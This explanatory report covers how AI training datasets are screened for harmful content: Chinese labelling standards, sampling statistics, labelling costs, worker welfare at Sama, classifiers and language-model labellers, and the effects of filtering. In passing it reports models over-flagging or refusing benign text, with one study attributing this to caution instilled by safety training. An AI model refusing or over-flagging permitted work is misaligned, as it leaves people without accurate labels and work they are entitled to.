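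For ordinary labels, which teach the model to do useful tasks, a person checks only a sample of each batch. If the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content, the company must discard the whole batch. This rule rewards a company for checking as little as possible, because a smaller sample is less likely to include harmful items. If 10 items in a batch of 10,000 are harmful, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

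The labelling standard adds an arbitrator, who settles disagreements, and a supervisor, who spot-checks everyone else's work. Both roles appeared in the 2024 draft, which is available in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The full final text is available in Chinese as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025).

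The final version differs from the draft in several ways.

| | 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of roles | Nobody may hold more than one role in a task | Only the labeller and the reviewer must be different people |
| Manual verification of results | By reviewers | By randomly chosen staff who did not work on the batch |
| Recommended share of safety labels | At least 30% of fine-tuning labels | At least 3% of all labels in the dataset |

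The looser separation of roles weakens arbitration. Read literally, the final text would let a labeller arbitrate their own dispute. But bringing in people who did not work on the batch is an improvement, because they have no stake in the earlier decisions.

Both versions require the company to discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail verification. They also require a record of every correction, with the old label, the new one, the times, and who made each. A company could use these records to calculate how often reviewers change labels, but not how often two people working independently would agree. The standard does not require kappa or any similar measure of agreement.

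The labelling standard and the training-data standard seem to conflict over deliberately bad answers. In one example from the State Administration for Market Regulation's labelling standard, a user asks how to download pirated software; the good answer declines, and the bad answer offers download addresses. The training-data standard allows no known harmful content in fine-tuning data after filtering, with no exception for bad answers. A company would presumably exempt them in practice, but its checkers would then need to know which answers are meant to be bad.

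### What counts as harmful

A Chinese pass rate is not comparable with a figure from a project that screens for abuse or pornography, because the Chinese rate covers more kinds of content. The main Chinese standard lists 31 risks, of which 29 count as illegal and unhealthy. Those 29 include discrimination, obscenity, invasion of privacy, copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.

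The list also includes political content. Its first group, violations of "socialist core values", covers incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and undermining national unity. In a note on the labelling draft, which has the same list, CSET describes this as censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule and of content that shows China in an unflattering light. An accurate history of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings could well count as harmful, so a company may have a higher pass rate partly because it has deleted more political criticism.

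The pass rate also weights every risk equally. A dataset passes at 96% whether the other 4% consists of copied recipes or calls for ethnic violence. In a dataset of a billion items, that 4% is 40 million.

None of the three standards defines an item, so companies can affect the result by choosing what counts as one. Suppose every document in a company's dataset has 50 sentences, and 20% of the documents contain one harmful sentence each. If each document is an item, the pass rate is 80% and the dataset fails. If each sentence is an item, the pass rate is 99.6% and the same dataset passes.

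### How much a 96% pass rate shows

A sample of 4,000 passes at 96% if reviewers find no more than 160 harmful items. The table shows how often a sample passes for different true shares of harmful items. The last column assumes reviewers miss a fifth of harmful items, as in the earlier example. Both columns assume reviewers never flag a harmless item.

| True harmful share | Chance of passing if reviewers find everything | Chance of passing if they miss a fifth |
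|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 4% | 52% | Almost 100% |
| 4.5% | 7% | 92% |
| 5% | Under 1% | 52% |
| 6% | Almost 0% | 1% |

If reviewers make no mistakes, the test is quite good at distinguishing a dataset that is 3% harmful from one that is 5% harmful. If they miss a fifth of the harmful items, a dataset that is 5% harmful looks 4% harmful on average and passes about half the time. The standards do not require a company to measure how many harmful items its reviewers miss, so an assessor who sees a pass rate of 96% can't tell which column applies.

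False flags distort the result in the other direction, and often by more. In the worked example, reviewers also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless items. If 2% of a dataset were harmful, they would flag 6.5% of all items, and the dataset would fail with a pass rate of 93.5% even though it was fairly clean. A company whose reviewers miss harmful items would therefore be more likely to pass than one whose reviewers are too strict.

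A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct for them. If r is recall, a is the share of harmless items that reviewers wrongly flag, and f is the share of all items they flag, then f = rp + a(1 − p), and so

p = (f − a) / (r − a)

With f = 6.5%, r = 80% and a = 5%, the formula gives the true harmful share of 2%. But the result is very sensitive to a. If the team thought its reviewers wrongly flagged 4% of harmless items, it would estimate a harmful share of 3.3%. If it thought they flagged 6%, it would estimate 0.7%.

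It is safer to have specialists recheck every flagged item, which would be about 260 items in a sample of 4,000. This removes the false flags, so the team only has to correct for misses. To estimate the misses, specialists could recheck a random sample of the items that reviewers passed. This takes more work because few of those items will be harmful. In this example, about 16 of the 3,740 passed items would be harmful, so a recheck of 500 would find about two.

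### Harm too rare for a sample to find

If reviewers find nothing harmful in 4,000 items, up to 0.075% of the dataset could still be harmful. In a dataset of a billion items, that is 750,000. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful items, the upper limit rises to about 940,000.

This may be acceptable for swearing, but not for material that should not be in the dataset at all. Suppose a collection of 5 billion images includes 1,000 sexual images of children. A random sample of 4,000 has a chance of less than one in 1,000 of including any of them, and a sample of 40,000 would raise that to only about 0.8%. A team has to search for such images instead, for instance by comparing every file with lists of known illegal images, and then have authorised people check the matches.

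The requirement that fine-tuning data contain no known harmful content has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A sample of 1,000 with no harmful examples is still consistent with a harmful share of up to 0.3%, or 300 examples in a dataset of 100,000. The wording, "no fewer than 10% or 1,000 items", may also allow a company with 2,000 examples to check only 200, which would raise that upper limit to 1.5%. Reading all 2,000 would be more sensible, and would take one person less than two weeks at two minutes each.

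### What the European Union asks for

The European Union has no comparable pass rate. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. In its July 2025 template for this summary, the European Commission asks for a general description of the measures, such as blacklists, keywords or classifiers, that providers took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. It does not ask how many items people read, how the provider chose them, or how many were illegal. The template also leaves out content that is offensive but legal, which is much of what reviewers usually judge.

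A provider could probably answer in two sentences that it blocked certain websites and ran a classifier, and readers would learn about as much as they do from many model reports. But the European summary is public, while the Chinese standards require companies to keep detailed records for assessors and don't require them to publish their pass rates. Outsiders can therefore read a European provider's description but have no measurement to check it against. For a Chinese company, they know the threshold it should meet but usually not its result.

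## What does review cost, and which parts can machines take over?

Reviewing a short comment costs a few cents, and a longer document can cost more than a dollar. These prices are what several projects paid divided by the number of labels they received.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* reports a cost of $416, a quarter of it platform fees, for 8,150 labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or about 5 cents per label. The researchers paid for 26 hours of work at £9 an hour, which allows 11 or 12 seconds per label. The comments were short, with a median of 14 words. For *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, 12 annotators earned $40 each and together gave each of 6,300 memes three labels, at about 2.5 cents per label.

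Longer items cost much more to review. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of having professional reviewers watch up to a minute of each of 1,500 videos at $974, or 65 cents per video. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a labelling project unrelated to harm, allowed students four minutes per document at €18.30 an hour, or €1.22 per document.

The best-known price for labelling harmful text comes from a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). It reported that OpenAI agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. If OpenAI paid for all nine hours, each passage cost between 45 cents and $1.61.

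The table shows what these prices would mean for a dataset of 100,000 items.

| Type of item | Price per reading | One review | Two reviews | Three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memes | $0.025 | $2,500 | $5,100 | $7,600 |
| Short comments | $0.051 | $5,100 | $10,200 | $15,300 |
| Text passages, at 250 per shift | $0.45 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $135,000 |
| Videos, up to one minute | $0.65 | $65,000 | $130,000 | $195,000 |
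| Text passages, at 70 per shift | $1.61 | $161,000 | $321,000 | $482,000 |
| Documents, at four minutes each | €1.22 | €122,000 | €244,000 | €366,000 |

The rows aren't fully comparable because Sama's rate also covered its offices, team leaders and quality checks, while the meme figure covers only the annotators' pay.

Adding an adjudicator to a double review is cheap. In the earlier example, two reviewers disagreed about 10% of the 10,000 items, so adjudication would raise the price of reviewing the short comments twice from $10,200 to about $10,700. Serial screening costs almost as much as two full reviews if the first round removes only a small share of the items.

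Unreliable workers can add far more to the cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a test of how people and models interpret the word "they", paid crowdworkers $41 per 100 examples labelled. All the workers were paid, but the study used only the answers of those it retained, so 100 usable examples cost $93. If a screening team had to discard the same share of its labels, one review of 100,000 comments would cost about $11,600 instead of $5,100.

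Cost already limits how much of a large dataset people read. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) covers roughly 98,000 social media posts about US elections. The researchers had people label only a random sample of 1,000, citing labour costs.

### The Sama contract

OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama in November 2021. Around three dozen workers in Kenya, split into three teams, labelled them for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier that detects toxic text, so the workers were labelling examples for a filter rather than reading a training corpus. The company built the classifier into ChatGPT and confirmed that the work also helped remove toxic data from training datasets.

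Perrigo examined hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. The companies disputed several points.

| Subject | Workers and documents | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $1.32 to $2 an hour | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Workload per shift | 150 to 250 passages | Sama: 70 passages |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; Sama repeatedly refused one worker individual sessions | Sama: licensed therapists offered individual and group sessions at any time |
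| Responsibility | Demands for productivity left little time for counselling | OpenAI: it set no productivity targets, and Sama managed pay and counselling |

OpenAI added that it had understood there would be a limit on exposure to explicit content and that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

All four workers interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Four interviews can't show how common such effects were among three dozen people. The evidence on pay is stronger because it includes payslips.

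Workers received only a small part of the hourly price. At 200 passages per shift, OpenAI would have paid 56 cents per passage, and the lowest-paid workers would have taken home about 6 cents of that. Doubling their take-home pay would have raised the price by about a tenth, ignoring taxes.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. This spared the workers further exposure to disturbing text but also cost them income. Most moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the job was how they supported their families.

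### Distress and protection

Some US workers report similar problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Some judged harmful content, while others rated search results or chatbot answers.

In the survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. Employers had asked 70% to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most workers said they could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. One worker at the contractor Telus feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints. These percentages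 are therefore not reliable estimates for the whole industry.

Most research on distress is about social media moderators. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a review of ways to support them, links repeated exposure to harmful content with a higher risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and depression. But studies that follow moderators over time are scarce, so the review also draws on research about emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers.

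*I've Seen Enough* (2025) covers a study of 166 moderators at an international contractor and a smaller US study. The US researchers compared moderators with technology support workers, including data labelers, who did not expect to handle large amounts of graphic material. They used clinical interviews as well as questionnaires, which makes the diagnoses more dependable. But comparing groups at one point in time can't fully separate the job's effects from differences that existed before people took it.

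Dataset reviewers may see disturbing material more or less often than moderators do, depending on their task. A reviewer who reads random web pages will mostly see harmless ones, while one who labels examples for a violence filter may read about violence all day.

Several protections change what reviewers see. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which blurring images and removing their colour improved reviewers' emotional responses without making their decisions worse. In another experiment, letting reviewers uncover parts of a blurred image when they needed to also reduced distress. *AURA* (2024) lists other measures researchers have studied, including muting the sound, hiding faces, slowing videos, therapy, and playing Tetris immediately after viewing.

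These methods suit images better than text. A reviewer can often recognise pornography through a blur, but judging a racist joke may depend on one word. The tool *HateBuffer* modifies hateful text before moderators read it. A screening team using it would have to let reviewers see the original wording when the criteria depend on it.

Limiting working time is a simpler protection. The annotators for *Directed Social Regard* signed consent forms and worked about 20 hours a week for eight weeks. Those who labelled the TikTok comments knew what the comments would contain, could stop without penalty, and were paid the same however fast they worked. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, proposes that workers spend at most six months to a year in sensitive roles, then transfer to other work at equivalent pay. The transfer would avoid the loss of income that followed the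 end of the Sama contract.

Protecting reviewers raises costs. For example, one paid hour of rest or counselling in every eight-hour day would add about 14% to the labour cost of each reading. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, recommends health standards specific to high-risk data work and binding international rules, so that companies can't avoid such costs by moving the work to a country with weaker protection.

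### Do poor conditions lower consistency?

US legislators wrote in a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review that low wages and constant surveillance also put the accuracy of AI systems at risk. This is plausible, but the surveys and interviews described here did not measure this effect.

The survey gives good evidence that many workers feel rushed. Of the 160 surveyed, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One worker reported having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. At Sama, 250 passages per shift would have left about two minutes for each, while a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. To meet that target, workers would have had to skim the longest passages and would probably have missed harmful lines near the end. But this is an inference from the arithmetic,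 because nobody compared the workers' labels with correct ones. Markiewicz's annotators became faster and more tired over four weeks, but their agreement with one another did not fall. However, they were working on a research project and did not face the threat of dismissal.

Only 14% of the surveyed workers said their employer's performance metrics were completely clear. Unclear metrics could make reviewers guess what their supervisors want, but no experiment described here tests this. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues gives much better evidence that unclear screening criteria, a separate problem, lower agreement. At Sama, one worker asked OpenAI whether a story in which consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. Without an answer, another worker could easily have labelled a similar story differently.

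Turnover probably matters too, since the median worker in the survey had been with their employer for only a year. Agreement fell in the stigma project when a new reviewer joined, though that is a single case.

An employer could test the effect of time pressure by giving randomly chosen reviewers longer time limits and comparing their recall with other reviewers' on hidden items with known answers.

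### How a few human labels can train a filter

Software can reduce how much people have to read by learning from a small set of human labels, as Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) show in *Toxicity of the Commons*. They wanted to filter Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly old books and newspapers. An existing classifier, trained on modern web text, gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted too strongly to words such as "army".

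They built a new filter in five steps.

1. People scored a set of 15 short texts from 0 to 3 for each of five harms, such as racial bias and violence, and settled on a final set of scores.
2. The researchers compared three language models with these scores. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high and refused the most. Llama 3.1 matched the human scores well, so they chose it and refined its instructions.
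3. Llama scored 2 million samples.
4. The researchers trained a classifier called Celadon on about 640,000 of these. Training adjusts a classifier's internal values until its predictions come closer to the labels it is given.
5. Celadon can then score far more text at low cost. The researchers proposed adding warnings to mildly toxic texts and rewriting the worst, but another team could use the same scores to delete documents.

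The first step is the weak point. Five harms with four possible scores each make 20 combinations, and the corpus samples came in nine languages, so 15 texts are too few to show whether Llama labels all of them well. Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence, and a classifier trained on its labels will tend to be too. Testing Celadon on more of Llama's labels would not reveal this problem, so the team would need new texts labelled by people.

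A human-labelled test set also helps a team choose the cut-off score for deletion. A lower cut-off deletes more harmful items but also more harmless ones, and the team can calculate both effects only if it knows the correct labels.

### Finding the next items to label

Finding training examples of rare harms by random sampling is expensive. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. To find 100 examples of each at random, people would have had to read about 250,000 prompts for self-harm and 590,000 for hateful threats. At 5 cents per prompt, that would cost about $12,500 and $29,000, respectively.

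The researchers used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps to choose what people label next. They began with examples written by GPT-3, because they had almost no real ones for some harms. They then repeated a cycle. The latest classifier scored a large random batch of user data, and software selected items from the batch in three ways:

- at random, so that some of the labelled data still resembled ordinary traffic;
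- from items with high scores, which were likely to be harmful;
- from items with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

The software then balanced the selection so that common kinds of data did not crowd out the rest. If one kind had 100 times as many candidates as another, it got only 10 times the weight. People labelled the selected items, the researchers retrained the classifier, and the cycle restarted.

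This captured up to 22 times as many harmful samples as random selection, and performance on rare categories improved by up to 10 times. At best, reviewers would read about 27,000 items instead of 590,000 to find 100 hateful threats. However, the second and third methods can't find harmful items that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Only the random part of the sample can include those, and it rarely will when the harm is this uncommon.

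Markov and colleagues also needed targeted samples to check the labels, because overall agreement is not very informative when harm is rare. For each category, they audited 10 items that reviewers had labelled as harmful and 10 that the classifier scored as probably harmful. They also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to score the other half. They then audited a sample of the items where the classifier disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed items.

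Active learning is less useful when harmful items are already easy to find. In the TikTok project, a language model first reduced 277,902 comments to 25,974 that concerned immigration, of which about a fifth were hostile to immigrants. The researchers then tested four methods of selecting comments for labelling, and none reliably beat random choice. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because a random sample of 530 comments from that pool would contain more than 100 hostile ones, while 530 random prompts would probably contain no hateful threats.

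### Language models as reviewers

Teams can now have a language model label a whole dataset instead of choosing a few items for people to read. In the TikTok project, GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The researchers trained classifiers on 24,774 of these labels and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels. Three of the four types of classifier performed better with the model's labels. When the researchers used 3,800 labels from each source, the results were about equal, so most of the advantage came from having more labels.

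The researchers overstate the saving when they put the cost of the model's labels at roughly a tenth of the human cost. They priced every human-labelled comment at the average of 8.3 cents, although each training comment had only one reading and the test comments had three or six. At 5.1 cents per reading, the 3,800 human labels cost about $194 instead of $316. The model's labels then cost about a seventh as much and covered more than six times as many comments.

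Using the same labels to delete comments automatically would be much riskier. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 61% of the comments it labelled hostile, so a team that deleted every flagged comment would have removed many that people judged acceptable. The human labels were also imperfect. An expert who relabelled 120 comments agreed with the majority on 88% of them.

The form of the question also affected the results. GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the comments as hostile when the researchers asked for a single judgement. When they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the share fell to 22%, close to the human figure.

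For *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), people checked the automatic safety labels on 1,000 pairs of generated captions and images. They agreed with 86% of the caption labels, which came from Llama 3.1, and 81% of the image labels. The image labels came from two specialised classifiers, one for nudity and one for a broader range of disturbing content, so only the 86% measures agreement with a language model.

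Raw agreement is higher for captions than for images, but the two figures have different baselines. The software called about 83% of the captions and 61% of the images unsafe. If people used that label as often as the software did, chance agreement would be about 72% for captions and 52% for images. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be lower for captions (about 0.51) than for images (about 0.60).

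Levi and colleagues compared six models with professional reviewers on videos covering three subjects: drugs, death and conflict, and children's content. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The reviewers scored 0.98 at a cost of $974, while the models scored 0.86 to 0.91 and cost $25 to $459. The comparison probably favors the reviewers, because the dataset's labels came from the reviewers themselves, with a senior colleague checking a sample. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells this kind of screening to advertisers. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

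A model with high recall can also flag many safe videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 98% of the risky videos, and 84% of its flags were correct. But because more than half of the test videos were risky, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 23% of the safe ones. In a dataset of 100,000 videos, 2% of them harmful, the same error rates would produce about 2,000 correct flags and 22,000 false ones. The safe videos in the test were probably harder to judge than ordinary videos, so the real number of false flags might be lower.

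Many of the models' mistakes came from words that only suggest harm. Two of the six models classified a video about a "grass dealer", a lawn care company, as drug content, and all six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The Gemini models labelled adult content about "sex toys" as children's content. In the TikTok project, every version of the two models tested flagged comments about border control at a rate 45 to 63 percentage points higher than people did. Human reviewers also make mistakes. One failed to recognise the fictional serial killer Dexter in a clip that all the video models classified correctly.

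Different models can also err in opposite directions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few texts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat labelled too many. The study's researchers attribute the excess labels to safety training that encouraged caution. A team that changes models halfway through a dataset could therefore change its removal standard even if its written criteria stay the same.

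### Which items should people check?

If people check only the items a model is unsure about, they miss its confident mistakes. In the TikTok project, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11–30% of their errors, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels.

Asking the same model to reconsider may not help either. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini screen abstracts for eight medical literature reviews. If the model reported less than high confidence or used words such as "unclear", they showed it a separate classifier's assessment and asked it to reconsider. They did this for 22% of the records, and the model changed none of its decisions.

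The test used one model and one kind of prompt, and the task was not harmful-content review, so it doesn't support the researchers' broad conclusion that current language models can't identify which of their own decisions need correction. An exact zero is also surprising enough that someone should repeat the test. Still, a team shouldn't count a second answer from the same model as an independent review. Disagreement between two different models, or between a model and a person, is more informative, though different models can still share mistakes, as they did with border control.

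It is safer to have people check everything the model flags and a random sample of what it passes. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 short comments are harmful, and a model flags 6,000 comments, including 1,600 of the harmful ones. Running the model costs about $110, and having people read the 6,000 flagged comments and a random 4,000 of the others costs about $510. The total is about $620, compared with $5,100 for people to review every comment once. The 4,000 unflagged comments would include about 17 harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many the model missed.

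This plan saves money but does much less to protect reviewers. They read 90% fewer comments but still see about 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful ones. 27% of the flagged comments are harmful, compared with 2% of the full dataset, so each hour of review is more disturbing. Time limits and counselling therefore matter more when a model screens the comments first. The TikTok researchers list less exposure to hostile content as an advantage of machine labelling, but teams lose most of that benefit if people have to check every flag.

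### Images that reviewers may not view

Sexual images of children need a different procedure, because ordinary reviewers generally may not lawfully view them, even to label them for removal.

Developers can search for known harmful images by matching hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, represents an image's visual pattern, so a resized or slightly edited copy gets a similar code. Authorised organisations, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, examine illegal images and keep lists of their hashes. A developer can compare a dataset with such a list, remove the matches and report them without anyone on its staff opening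 the files.

The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in it. Thiel narrowed the search with the dataset's own automatic safety scores, checked the candidates with PhotoDNA, and looked for images similar to the matches. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of the suspected images. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations.

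The suspected images were fewer than one in a million of the dataset's links, far too rare for a spot check to find. Thiel's count is probably too low, because hash lists cover only images that someone has already identified, and many of the links no longer worked. A new photograph or an AI-generated image won't match a list unless it closely resembles a known image.

A classifier might recognise new images of child sexual abuse, but developers can't build one the usual way, by collecting examples and paying people to label them. Sama's work for OpenAI shows how collecting images can go wrong. In February 2022, Sama delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images for a separate project. Perrigo saw a billing document that put some of them in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions mentioning illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication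 and said it had never wanted such images, had not opened them, and did not need them for its pretraining filters.

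## What does removing flagged content do to the dataset and the model?

Deleting a document also deletes whatever was useful in it. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues had two people weigh the reasons for and against deleting individual sentences, and compared their answers with the output of seven automatic systems.

The researchers took sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out those that mention someone's gender or region of origin. They tested four pretraining filters. Two are word lists. Hatebase contains mainly racist and misogynist slurs, and the Shutterstock list contains mainly sexual words. The other two are classifiers, one from the open corpus Dolma and the other HateBERT, which was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. They also tested Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard,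 safety classifiers that developers normally use to check a chatbot's prompts and answers.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the safety classifiers flagged. The table shows some of their reasons, with the number of sentences for each.

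| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Racial objectification | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political view | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

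Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, but one student wanted to keep it for people who have warts. All four filters passed an advert for sexual webcam shows that a student found objectifying. But the students' own standard was not always clear. The researchers list the webcam advert under reasons to remove and an advert for call girls in Hyderabad under reasons to keep. Anyone writing a rule from these judgments would have to explain the difference.

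The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply that each student wanted to remove about a sixth of the sample on average, and that when one wanted to remove a sentence, the other agreed slightly more than half the time. The students would have removed only 11.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, so a flag was weak evidence that a sentence should be removed. This comparison is rough because the researchers don't explain how they combined the two answers when the students disagreed.

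The 88.5% can't be applied to everything a filter deletes from a corpus. The researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and safety classifiers disagreed, so the sample probably has too few blatant cases that every system flags. Every sentence also came from a page that mentions gender or origin. Two students from one research team can't represent everyone who might object to a text.

### Whose mentions disappear?

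The audit also compares how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans. All three safety classifiers also flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans at unusually high rates.

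The researchers conclude that all four filters over-flag these groups, but their figures support this only for the Shutterstock list. Hatebase flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people (3.5% compared with 5.7%). Dolma's classifier flagged women only slightly more often than men (25.5% versus 23.5%), and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because the researchers calculated them only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters together flag 10 sentences about group A and 40 about group B. The Shutterstock list accounts for 8 of the 10 and 20 of the 40. The audit's method would give the list a flag rate of 80% for group A and 50% for group B, even though the list would remove more than twice as many sentences about group B.

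The figure for Central Americans therefore means that nearly every flagged sentence about them contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. Many of these sentences may come from pornographic sites that advertise performers by nationality. The audit doesn't report the students' verdicts separately for this group, so it can't show how much of the text was worth keeping.

An earlier experiment by Stranisci and Hardmeier, in the same paper as their survey of 55 model reports, gives a better idea of how much a filter deletes because it counts all mentions of a group. They searched five samples of about 100,000 web pages each for the names of people with Wikipedia pages. They used Wikidata, a public database, to sort these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in the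 West. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
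| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and most of the classifiers removed women more often than men, sometimes three or four times as often. Hatebase removed post-colonial people more often than Westerners of the same gender, but the Shutterstock list removed them less often.

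These filters remove so little that their effect on the whole dataset is small. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and would make up about 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The under-representation of women comes almost entirely from the web pages, or from who has a Wikipedia page. Losses may still be larger in particular subjects. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which suggests that the filters were partly doing what developers wanted. A team would have to read some of the deleted text to find out whether the filters also removed interviews and biographies along with the pornography.

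The last two filters in the table select for quality rather than safety, and they removed men more often. They are also poor at removing harmful text. The filter based on Reddit links removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the remaining text.

### What happens when developers remove toxic text

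Removing toxic text from a dataset usually produces a model that writes less toxic text. But the model may become worse at recognising toxic text, and later safety training may work less well.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues provided much of the early evidence in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), on different versions of two public text datasets. To find toxic documents, they used Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled. Removing more of these documents made the models write toxic text less often, but also made them worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning for that task.

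Ordinary question answering also got worse. Removing 24% of C4, a large web corpus, lowered average performance by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Removing only the most toxic 2% made almost no difference. Longpre and colleagues point out that the models may have done worse because they had less training data. That probably isn't the only reason, since removing the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores raised performance by 1.7%. Quality filters improved most results even when they removed more than half of the data, but they also made the models write more toxic text. This increase fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding about what such filters leave behind.

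Developers rarely release a model without further training after pretraining, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic pretraining text makes that later training easier or harder. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data.

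They then tried several ways to reduce toxic output. One was steering, which means finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifting the activity away from it while the model writes. The table compares models trained with and without 4chan posts on two sets of prompts. Lower scores are better in every column, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

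| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

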